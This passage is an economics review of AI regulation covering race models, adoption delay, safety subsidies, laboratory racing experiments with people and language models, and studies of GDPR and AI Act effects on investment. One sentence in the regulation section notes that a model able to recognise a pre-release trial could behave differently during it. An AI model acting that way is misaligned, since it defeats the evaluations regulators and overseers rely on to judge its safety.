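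As the race models suggest, a large company may instead want a common rule so that it can afford to be careful. In the earlier example of a month's extra testing, a company that bore half the harm would save $25 million by testing. It wouldn't test alone at a cost of $30 million, but it would test at a cost of $20 million if its competitor had to test too. The two companies in Laufer's model would likewise be willing to pay for a law that bound them both.

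Public support for regulation is consistent with either motive, but the two motives predict different behaviour:

| What to observe | Company that wants to raise rivals' costs | Company that wants a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| A bill offers public money to cover small developers' compliance costs | Opposes the payments | Accepts them |
| A bill exempts small developers with weak models | Opposes the exemption | Accepts it |
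| The company's own safety spending after the law takes effect | Hardly changes | Rises |

The first test is the easiest to interpret, because the payments remove only the cost disadvantage and keep the safety standard the same for everyone. An exemption is harder to interpret if it covers small developers with very capable models, since a careful company could reasonably object to that. Spending after the law takes effect is probably better evidence than public statements, which carry little risk when a bill is unlikely to pass. A company can also have both motives.

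### Waiting while the risks are unknown

Regulation can also control how quickly people start using AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that might cause a disaster after many sectors have adopted it. Some of those sectors would be unable to return to their old technology. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is.

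In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to:

0.2 × e⁻¹ / (0.8 + 0.2 × e⁻¹) = 8.4%

The best plan is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then add others as confidence grows. In an example where the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

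In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and that a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large gains still to come. If the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies adopt too early because they count only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology could correct this. Suppose companies in one sector ignore damage equal to the sector's whole output each year. With the slower-growing technology, the formula for the tax, as a share of output, gives:

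0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 / (0.04 − 0.026) = 36%

The first three numbers are the chance that a disaster is coming, its yearly arrival rate if it is, and the chance that the sector can't go back. The denominator is the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate. After 20 years without a disaster, the tax would fall to about 15%.

A uniform tax across sectors would delay adoption of the technology but could not change which sectors adopt it first. Social media companies, for example, might still adopt early if they profited from disinformation that harmed democracy. Temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors could therefore work better than a uniform tax, and combining the two could work better still.

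The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on the inputs. If a disaster would typically arrive within two years instead of twenty, two safe years would be as reassuring as twenty are in the example. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the risks equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mostly through use, limited trials make more sense than waiting.

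Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes can't produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't tell what each one believes. For example, a developer convinced that its model is harmless would expect to pay nothing under a tax on harm. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the model. The European Commission can already have a model withdrawn, but the AI Act does not require a public trial first. A trial would reveal less about a model that could recognise the trial and behave differently during it.

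### Paying for safety

Governments could subsidise safety, but a subsidy for computing power can make AI more dangerous. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, competing developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. Doubling both uses multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by:

2^(α − θβ)

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a better-performing model safe. If α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by 29% when θ is 2 and rise by 19% when θ is 0.5. Higher prices for computing power would therefore make identical developers safer when θ is 2 and less safe when θ is 0.5.

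A small subsidy to just one developer can lower safety by encouraging it to compete harder on performance. A very large one can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer keep up and the developer can concentrate on safety. Choosing a safety-conscious developer reliably helps only if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals. The safest result in this model is close to a monopoly, so a government that wanted both safety and competition would need a different policy.

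Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes rewarding safety directly in several ways:

- Developers would get tax credits for safety research, like those that encouraged American drug companies to develop treatments for rare diseases.
- Customers would get a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for using AI with a safety certificate.
- Safer developers would get priority for government contracts.
- Inventors of safety techniques could patent them but would have to license them to rivals on fair terms.
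- A presidential medal and a public ranking would recognise the best safety work.

These rewards may be easier to enact than penalties, and the customer credit could influence foreign developers that want American customers. Arbel argues that even rich companies would respond, because a credit changes how they spend their next dollar. As evidence that safety teams currently lose out on resources, Arbel notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the company's computing power but gave it 1% to 2%.

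In the earlier example from Tsoy's model, a 25% credit for firms' safety data would raise each firm's total from 10 units to about 11.5. The government would also subsidize data the firms would have bought anyway.

The most serious objection to subsidizing safety research is that it is hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable. Models often score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. Arbel would require audits, and thinks it would be irrational for companies to design elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies. But a company could easily relabel work it was already doing as safety research.

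Prizes are harder to exploit in this way, but their effects are also hard to measure. Arbel cites a US workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Some of that difference may be because safe workplaces are more likely to join.

Rewards can favour large companies too. An ordinary tax credit is worth little to a start-up that has no profits to tax, and a safety certificate is another fixed cost. Paying the credit in cash and covering small developers' certification fees would reduce both problems.

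## Laboratory experiments on racing

Experiments can test whether people cut safety when they race, as many economic models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paid participants played companies competing for "technological supremacy". They tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, but the evidence that falling behind made them reckless is weaker than the title suggests.

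### The rules of the game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and paired them at random. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player's company forward by 1, and unsafe development moved it forward by 1.5.

The two companies also shared 4 points each round in proportion to their speed, and a company that chose safe paid 1 point for its precautions. This gave a player the following points per round:

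| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there was a 20% chance that it would end, which makes the average race nine rounds long. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

Winners and tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% risk. Losers had no risk and kept their points from each round.

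Two players who always chose safe would earn an average of 59 points each. If both always chose unsafe, they would average 61.2 points each with a 10% maximum risk, 27.2 with 60% and 6.8 with 90%. Unsafe choices in the 10% group therefore do not show that competition led players to a bad outcome, since both would earn slightly more if both chose unsafe.

### Why a trailing player gambles

Suppose the maximum risk is 60%. The leader chose unsafe in round 1 while the other player chose safe, and both chose safe in rounds 2 to 4. The leader is now at 4.5 and the trailing player at 4. If round 5 turns out to be the last, their expected points for the whole race are:

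| Choices in round 5 | Trailing player | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 4.6 | 93.6 |
| Only the trailing player unsafe | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Only the leader unsafe | 4.2 | 81.9 |
| Both unsafe | 5.6 | 81.6 |

The trailing player does better by choosing unsafe whatever the leader does. If the leader chooses safe, choosing unsafe produces a tie, and half the prize far outweighs the 12% risk of a setback. If the leader also chooses unsafe, the trailing player still loses the race but takes no risk, because losers can't suffer a setback.

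The leader prefers to choose safe if the trailing player does too. But a leader who expects the trailing player to gamble does better by also choosing unsafe, for a payoff of 81.6 instead of 49.3. In the real game, nobody knew which round would be the last, so a trailing player who put off the gamble risked the race ending first.

### What participants did

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of whether they understood the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people and their choices from round 2 onwards:

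| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also measured each person's appetite for risk before the race, using a choice of gambles, but it did not predict unsafe choices.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the earlier results. This group made unsafe choices at a higher rate, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. Some of the difference in unsafe choices may therefore be due to who took part.

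The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In one version of the analysis, a participant with a 50% chance of making an unsafe move after the opponent made a safe one would have about a 70% chance after the opponent made an unsafe one. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for this, the estimated effect fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

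The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, being one step further behind was associated with a higher chance of an unsafe choice, rising from, say, 50% to 57%. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After choosing unsafe themselves, however, players were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again if they were further ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these comparisons in advance, so a result this close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 could easily be chance.

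### The four strategies

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that earn more. It has four strategies:

- Always Safe chooses safe in every round.
- Always Unsafe chooses unsafe in every round.
- Conditionally Safe starts with safe, then copies the opponent's previous move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with unsafe, then copies the opponent's previous move.

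Always Safe does badly even when the maximum risk is 90%. An opponent who chooses unsafe once, in round 1, stays half a step ahead for the rest of the race. Over nine rounds that opponent has a 10% risk of a setback and expects about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

When players strongly favour strategies that earn more, Always Unsafe is the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Conditionally Safe succeeds partly because it loses to a rival who always chooses unsafe. It falls half a step behind in round 1 and stays there, earning 16.6 points on average with no risk of a setback, whereas matching the rival from the start would earn only 6.8.

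This version of the model predicts almost no unsafe choices at 90%, but participants chose unsafe more than half the time. To fit their behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak. In the fitted model, a player comparing strategies would switch to one that earned 50 points more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice were random. The fit therefore provides little evidence about which strategies people were using, beyond showing that their choices were erratic.

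### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game in August 2026, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

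Each model also played more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Opus 5 reacted far more sharply to the maximum risk than people did, choosing the unsafe option almost every time when that risk was low and almost never when it was high.

Describing a company's executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference to their choices.

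Pham and colleagues then ran races among three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew. This is weak evidence against Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction that more firms make a race more dangerous, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies split 4 points a round regardless of their number, so if all of them chose safe, each earned a third of a point with three companies but lost a fifth of a point with five.

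It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Showing it the points and risk that would follow from each choice raised the share of unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the rules hadn't changed. Such models are a poor basis for a company to predict what its rivals will do.

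### How far the results apply to companies

The biggest limitation of the human experiment is that every participant had a rival. Without a group playing alone, the experiment cannot separate the effect of competition on unsafe play from the effect of the extra points for choosing unsafe.

Other experiments have compared people's behaviour with and without competition, though not in AI races. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) asked 45 research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally, then ran all of them with 18,123 participants. On average it did, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect varied so much between designs that, if the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about a third of them. A single experiment on racing, however careful, is therefore a weak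 basis for a general claim about competition.

The setback in the race game also differs from the harms that most concern regulators because it affects only the winner, so a reckless player endangers nobody else. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt others, or less careful if others would bear most of the harm, and this game can't show which.

Players had little money at stake. The 100-point prize was worth £2, on top of a fixed payment of £2, and choosing the unsafe option earned less than 3 pence extra per round. A company risks far more, but its board, lawyers and safety staff can object to a reckless decision. In the game, each player decided alone, within two minutes, and could see the rival's exact position and risk. Real developers know much less about each other, which could make them less likely to retaliate or more likely to assume the worst.

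Experience might make people more sensitive to falling behind. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, tested 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Underperforming professionals took more risk when they could see a ranking, even when it didn't affect their pay. Students took more risk only when they were paid for ranking high. So the weak effect among Prolific participants doesn't rule out a stronger one among executives who care about being first.

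The racing experiments also leave out customers, who could discourage developers from cutting safety. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling and Weber (2013) set up a laboratory market in which cheap production harmed third parties. Many buyers paid more for the harmless product, and responsible behaviour generally survived when more sellers competed. Customers of AI companies may have less influence on safety if they can't tell which model is safer.

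### Regulation in the laboratory

Neither AI race experiment tested any form of regulation. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that governments should reduce competitive pressure through transparency, monitoring and coordination, but their experiment doesn't show that any of these would work.

Liability has been tested more. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012), students could pay a small sum to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident would cost another participant everything they had in the experiment.

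| Rule | Decisions to pay for safety |
|---|---|
| No liability | 52% |
| Strict liability (the injurer always pays) | 67% |
| Negligence (the injurer pays only if it skipped the precaution) | 71% |

Liability made students pay for safety more often, but the effect was much smaller than theory predicted. A purely selfish person would never pay for safety without liability, yet students did so about half the time. However, they had no competitor, and might have been less willing to pay if doing so had meant losing a race.

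*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009) included competition in a market where sellers knew more than buyers about what the buyers needed, as car mechanics often do. Competition between sellers lowered prices, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient. The details of a liability rule also matter. *Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) found that holding a group of wrongdoers liable together could encourage people to cause harm, and to do so in larger groups. A law that divided the damages for an accident among several careless developers might have the same flaw.

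A more informative experiment would keep the race game but make a setback hurt a third person, and would randomly assign pairs to one of four conditions:

- Neither player faces a fine for choosing unsafe.
- One player faces a fine and the other doesn't.
- Both players face the same fine.
- Neither player faces a fine, but a player who causes a setback must compensate the victim.

A further group would play without a rival, to measure the effect of competition. Another treatment could let rivals agree to play safe. Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel (2022) ran a similar comparison in *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, varying whether two firms could coordinate on selling a less harmful product.

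The second and third conditions would test Gan's prediction that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If players who face a fine choose the safe option more often when their rival faces it too, covering both players has an effect beyond that of the penalty itself. If they behave the same in both conditions, the size of the penalty matters more than whom it covers.

Only a large fine would change a selfish player's choice. In the worked example, the trailing player gains 44.7 points by gambling when the leader plays safe. If inspectors checked one unsafe choice in five, the fine would have to exceed 223 points, more than twice the prize, and few players would have enough points to pay it.

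## Statistical studies of investment, entry and concentration after European regulation

Because governments don't assign laws at random, economists usually estimate a law's effect on investment by comparing places it covers with places it doesn't. Most of this evidence comes from Europe's 2018 data protection law. Research on the AI Act is newer and much weaker.

### How difference-in-differences works

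The standard method is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that a law covers with the change over the same period in a group it doesn't cover. The invented figures below are yearly numbers of venture capital deals, in which investors buy shares in young companies:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| United States | 200 | 220 | +10% |

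European deals fell from 100 to 90 after the law, while American deals grew by 10% without it. If European deals had grown at the same rate, there would have been 110, so the law's estimated effect is 90/110 − 1, or −18%, rather than the 10% fall seen in Europe alone.

That condition is called the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, but researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in the years before it. The estimate also depends on whether the trends are assumed to be parallel in numbers or in percentages. If Europe would have gained the same number of deals as the United States (20) rather than the same percentage, the estimated effect would be −25%.

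This method is hard to apply to AI, partly because companies knew about the AI Act long before they had to obey it. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, it became law in 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since then. Founders could have reacted at any of these points. If European deals in the example had already fallen from 100 to 95 by the start of the "before" period, the estimated effect would be −14%. Measuring from the earliest date avoids this problem but leaves several years in which other events could affect the result.

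One of those things was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that generative AI led to more new firms in areas that already had more AI activity, even after excluding areas with none. If the same was true between continents, the generative AI boom would have favoured the United States. If the boom raised European deals by 50% and American deals by 100%, and the law had no effect, the method would still produce an estimated 25% loss in European deals.

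American developers are also an imperfect comparison group, because the AI Act applies to those that sell in the EU. It may slow them down too, which would make the estimated effect too small.

AI activity is also hard to measure. Researchers have to rely on keywords, patent classes and private indices, many of which are ratios. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. In the summer of 2024, the share of comparisons involving Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6% to 16.4%, mainly because new models had joined the site. Claude's win rate against the same opponents hardly changed. Similarly, AI's share of European investment could fall just because investors put more money into something else.

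### Venture capital after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how organisations collect and use personal data. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Like the AI Act, it applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, found that European start-ups soon had fewer and smaller deals relative to American ones. A larger study, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, asked which investors had pulled back. It used 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 and counted them by month in 24 European countries, including Britain, and in each American state. In simplified form, its equation is:

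expected deals = exp(place + month + local economy + β₁ × EU from April 2016 to May 2018 + β₂ × EU after May 2018)

The place term accounts for lasting differences, such as California having more start-ups than Portugal. The month term removes anything that affected all places at once. β₂ measures how much European deals changed relative to American ones between the period before April 2016 and the period after the GDPR became enforceable. A β₂ of −0.231 means a fall of 20.6%, because e^(−0.231) is 0.794.

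| Lead investor | Number of deals for European start-ups | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| American | −20.6% | −13.2% |
| European | −13.0% (not significant) | −4.5% (not significant) |

All four figures are relative to American start-ups. New companies and those that relied on data lost the most. The law's enforcement significantly affected transatlantic investment, but its passage in 2016 did not. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper, put the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and noted that the gap narrowed over time.

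Some of the American investors changed their role instead of leaving. European deals became about 37% more likely to include investors from both sides of the Atlantic, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. A local partner can check a start-up's legal compliance at lower cost than an investor in California can.

The percentages may also overstate Europe's loss. If investors moved 10 deals from Europe to the United States in the earlier example, European deals would fall from 100 to 90 and American deals would rise from 200 to 210. Europe would have lost 10% of its deals, but the estimate would be 14%, because the deals that moved also raised the American figure.

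In a revision with the same title, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a triple-difference design, comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. This removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a general economic slump in Europe. Deals in data-heavy European industries that included American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

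This is the most convincing of the three designs, because any other cause would have to affect data-heavy European companies in particular. But the outcome measure is narrow, since a deal would count as lost if its American investor took on a European partner, even if the start-up received the same amount of money.

Some start-ups gained from the GDPR. IAPP's *Academic report*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals, described research that found investment in European start-ups fell 36% after the GDPR but rose 50% for those specialising in privacy or security. A law requiring AI testing or audits could similarly help companies that sell those services.

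### Concentration among websites' suppliers

Websites hire other companies to show advertisements, host videos, count visitors and connect to social media. Many of these suppliers handle visitors' personal data, so the GDPR made using them a legal risk. For *Privacy & Market Concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 with software that recorded each site's suppliers. They connected through France so that the sites would treat them as European visitors.

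| | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | −15% | Back to its earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% | Back to its earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Concentration rose because websites mostly kept their biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and dropped smaller ones. A supplier can therefore gain market share without gaining a customer. Suppose four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 client websites, which gives a Herfindahl index of 3,000. If the websites end 15 of these 100 contracts, all with the two smallest suppliers, leaving them with 10 and 5, the index rises to 3,633.

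The short-run result is strong even though the study has no proper comparison group. About three-quarters of the drop happened within two days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of anything else that would make thousands of websites drop suppliers then. The end-of-year results are less certain. Websites had been adding suppliers for years, so a return to the old level could still leave them with fewer than they would have had without the law.

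Weak enforcement may also explain the recovery. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and many websites kept sharing data before visitors had agreed to it. The market might have stayed more concentrated if websites had expected fines. The study appeared in the journal *Management Science* as *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), which gives it more standing than most research in this field.

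After the GDPR took effect, websites with few European visitors cut more suppliers than websites with many. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the GDPR bases its maximum fine on worldwide revenue, so a company with little business in Europe risks a large fine for a small market. The AI Act also bases its maximum fines on worldwide revenue. A developer with few European customers may therefore have more reason to stay out of the EU than one that earns much of its revenue there.

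### Apps that left and apps that never came

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) report the largest estimates in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%.

Janßen and colleagues found new apps through Google's suggestions of similar apps, and more than half of all apps first appeared in their data after the quarter in which they launched. A simple count would therefore show too few new apps towards the end of the period, with or without the GDPR. To correct for this, the researchers compared apps found within the same length of time after launch.

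They also asked whether the missing apps would have succeeded. If developers could predict success, total use would fall much less than entry, because a law that raised costs would mainly discourage apps that few people wanted. If nobody could predict it, the law would prevent hits and failures alike, and use would fall as much as entry. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as entry did, which is closer to the second case. Using an economic model of the market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting the value of better privacy.

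Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that it would take down apps that didn't meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps without a proper privacy policy. The number of apps in its store began to fall sharply almost two months before the GDPR took effect, with 116,654 disappearing in one day. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

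The objection seriously weakens the finding about apps leaving, because the GDPR should have affected both stores. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues showed that entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But the fall could still be partly due to a worldwide slowdown in app development. The GDPR covers any app with European users, so there were few unaffected apps to compare with.

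### What carries over to AI

The GDPR studies suggest that a law can affect different decisions at different times. Developers planning a new app have to consider costs over its whole life, so entry can fall as soon as a law looks likely, whereas those with an existing app can keep collecting revenue until the law takes effect. For AI, the founding of start-ups might therefore have responded to the 2021 proposal, while any withdrawal of existing models would come closer to August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It is too early for much evidence on withdrawals.

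Concern about liability could also favour large AI developers, as it favoured large web suppliers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model may prefer a supplier with a big legal department. This may not happen quickly, though, because replacing an AI model usually takes more work than removing an advertising tool from a web page.

The AI Act's effects will probably differ in size from the GDPR's. The GDPR restricted the use of personal data, the main source of revenue for many apps and advertising companies, and it applied to almost everyone at once, whereas the AI Act's strictest duties for models fall on only a few developers. The Act could still discourage investors who don't know which rules will apply to a start-up, as the GDPR seems to have done.

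### AI start-ups after April 2021

AI start-up formation in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after the Commission proposed the AI Act, according to data from the commercial database Crunchbase. The comparison covers more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023, and the decline remains after several checks, including one that accounts for the GDPR.

This is the most direct evidence that the Act discouraged new companies, but it can't separate the Act's effect from that of the AI boom. The data end before the Act became law, so any effect must come from founders anticipating it. The later period also includes more than a year after ChatGPT's release, when American start-ups benefited from being near the leading developers and their investors.

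The same data show only a slight and temporary effect from the GDPR, an enforceable law on the data AI companies use. It would be surprising if the AI Act discouraged these companies more while it was still a proposal under negotiation. That is possible if founders expected it to be much stricter, but a faster AI boom in the United States would be a simpler explanation.

New companies can also take time to appear in a database, as new apps did. If European start-ups appear later than American ones, because they raise money later or get less press coverage, the data for the most recent years would show a European decline that disappears once the missing companies are added.

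Two further comparisons would help. One would use data only up to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The other would compare AI start-ups with other software start-ups in Europe and the United States, using the same triple-difference design as the GDPR study. A general weakness in European entrepreneurship would affect both kinds of company, while the AI Act should mostly affect AI start-ups. This comparison still could not remove the effects of an AI boom that was stronger in the United States.

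### Medical AI

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, compared regulatory approvals, new patent filings and venture capital funding for AI-enabled medical devices before and after the AI Act was announced. Over the six years studied, they found no lasting, statistically significant change in most of their data. The exception was a set of OECD figures in which averages differed between EU and other countries. This is weak evidence of an effect, since the countries may have differed before the announcement too.

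It is reasonable to expect little change in this industry because medical devices already needed approval under other EU laws, and the AI Act's postponed rules for them don't apply yet. Devices approved soon after the announcement had also been in development for years. Regulators can learn something useful about medical devices from the result, but little about companies that build general-purpose models.

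A result of "no significant change" is informative only if the study could have detected a change of a realistic size. Bertamini and colleagues give a formula for the smallest effect that a study of several countries can reliably detect:

smallest detectable effect = (t₁ + t₂) × standard error

The two t values in the formula depend on how many countries effectively contribute information. Bertamini and colleagues applied the formula to a link between AI hiring and employment growth in 24 European countries. A few countries contributed so much of the information that the study was equivalent to one with 2.3 equally informative countries. With a standard error of 0.2405, the smallest detectable effect was 2.13 percentage points, about 4.5 times the estimate of 0.47. If all 24 countries had contributed equally, the smallest detectable effect would have been about 0.7 points. Studies of the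 AI Act that rely on a handful of large European economies may have the same weakness.

### Patents and research spending

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reach the most optimistic conclusion. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, they argue that the GDPR, the EU's climate programme and the AI Act did not suppress innovation, and that the last two encouraged it when combined with public funding.

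For AI, they compared European patent applications in 2021 with the yearly average for 2016 to 2020. Applications from the EU rose by 97.9%, those from the United States by 78.6% and those from the rest of the world by 102.3%. These figures can hardly show the effect of the AI Act, because the "after" period is a single year that began before the Commission proposed the Act in April, and much of the research behind the applications must have started earlier.

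Tomić and Dragičević also used synthetic control, which builds an artificial EU from a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before the proposal. The mix was about half United States, with smaller weights for Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. The AI share of patents ended up 3.8 percentage points higher in the EU than in the mix. To test whether this gap could be due to chance, they repeated the exercise for the 11 other countries in the comparison, as if each had proposed the Act. The EU's result ranked seventh of twelve, which gives a p-value of 7/12, or 0.58, so chance could easily explain the gap.

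Patent counts also depend heavily on which patents researchers include. After the GDPR, privacy-related applications grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States. When Tomić and Dragičević kept only "high-quality" patents, growth was higher in the EU, at 70.9% compared with 44.2% in the United States. But a patent passed this filter if its applicants came from more than one country or its inventors came from at least three, so the filter may measure international cooperation as much as quality. It would include a joint filing by a German and a French company but not one by companies in California and Texas.

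The paper's best-known figure is that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of GDP (1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%). It comes from a comparison of 33 countries between 2005 and 2023, before the AI Act became law. The comparison measures regulation with an OECD index of general product-market rules, not AI law.

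The paper attributes 2% of the gap to regulation, 51% to fragmented capital markets, 48% to the mix of industries, 34% to public research spending, 12% to venture capital and 8% to market size. These shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap, so the 2% can't be read as one part of a whole. The estimate still makes it unlikely that general regulation is the main reason Europe spends less on research. But a specific law could keep small AI companies out of the market without changing a country's total research spending.

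Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the AI Act from those of the public money that came at almost the same time, including the EU's €43 billion programme for computer chips. If the law reduced AI research and the subsidies increased it, the data would show only the combined result.

Tomić and Dragičević are less cautious in disputing claims that European talent is moving to America. They infer a net flow of talent towards Europe because, in 2022, European applicants filed about 98 AI patents invented in the United States, while American applicants filed about 77 invented in the EU. But a patent lists where the inventor lives when the company applies. A French researcher who moves to California and joins an American company counts as an American inventor, so these figures would miss the people the claim is about.

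### Why the results disagree

| Outcome | Result | What the "after" period covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups, in Crunchbase data | Fewer in the EU relative to the US | April 2021 to 2023 | Includes the start of the ChatGPT boom |
| Medical AI, in Graham and Nur Akcan | No lasting significant change in most data | Time after the Act's announcement | Most new duties for these products haven't started |
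| AI patents, in Tomić and Dragičević | Faster growth in the EU than in the US | 2021 only | Too early to show an effect |
| Research spending, in Tomić and Dragičević | About 2% of the gap linked to regulation | No separate period; data for 2005 to 2023 | Measures general regulation, not AI law |

These results are more compatible than their conclusions. Founders could have started fewer companies while large European manufacturers filed more AI patents, and neither change would be much evidence about medical devices. The start-up comparison measures the most relevant outcome and covers the longest period after the proposal, but it also faces the most serious rival explanation. The patent and medical results are mainly evidence against a large, immediate collapse in European AI, and don't rule out a moderate loss of new companies.

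These studies also do not show whether regulation keeps developers from competing to build frontier models. There are too few frontier developers for the usual statistical methods, and a single decision by Mistral could change the European result.

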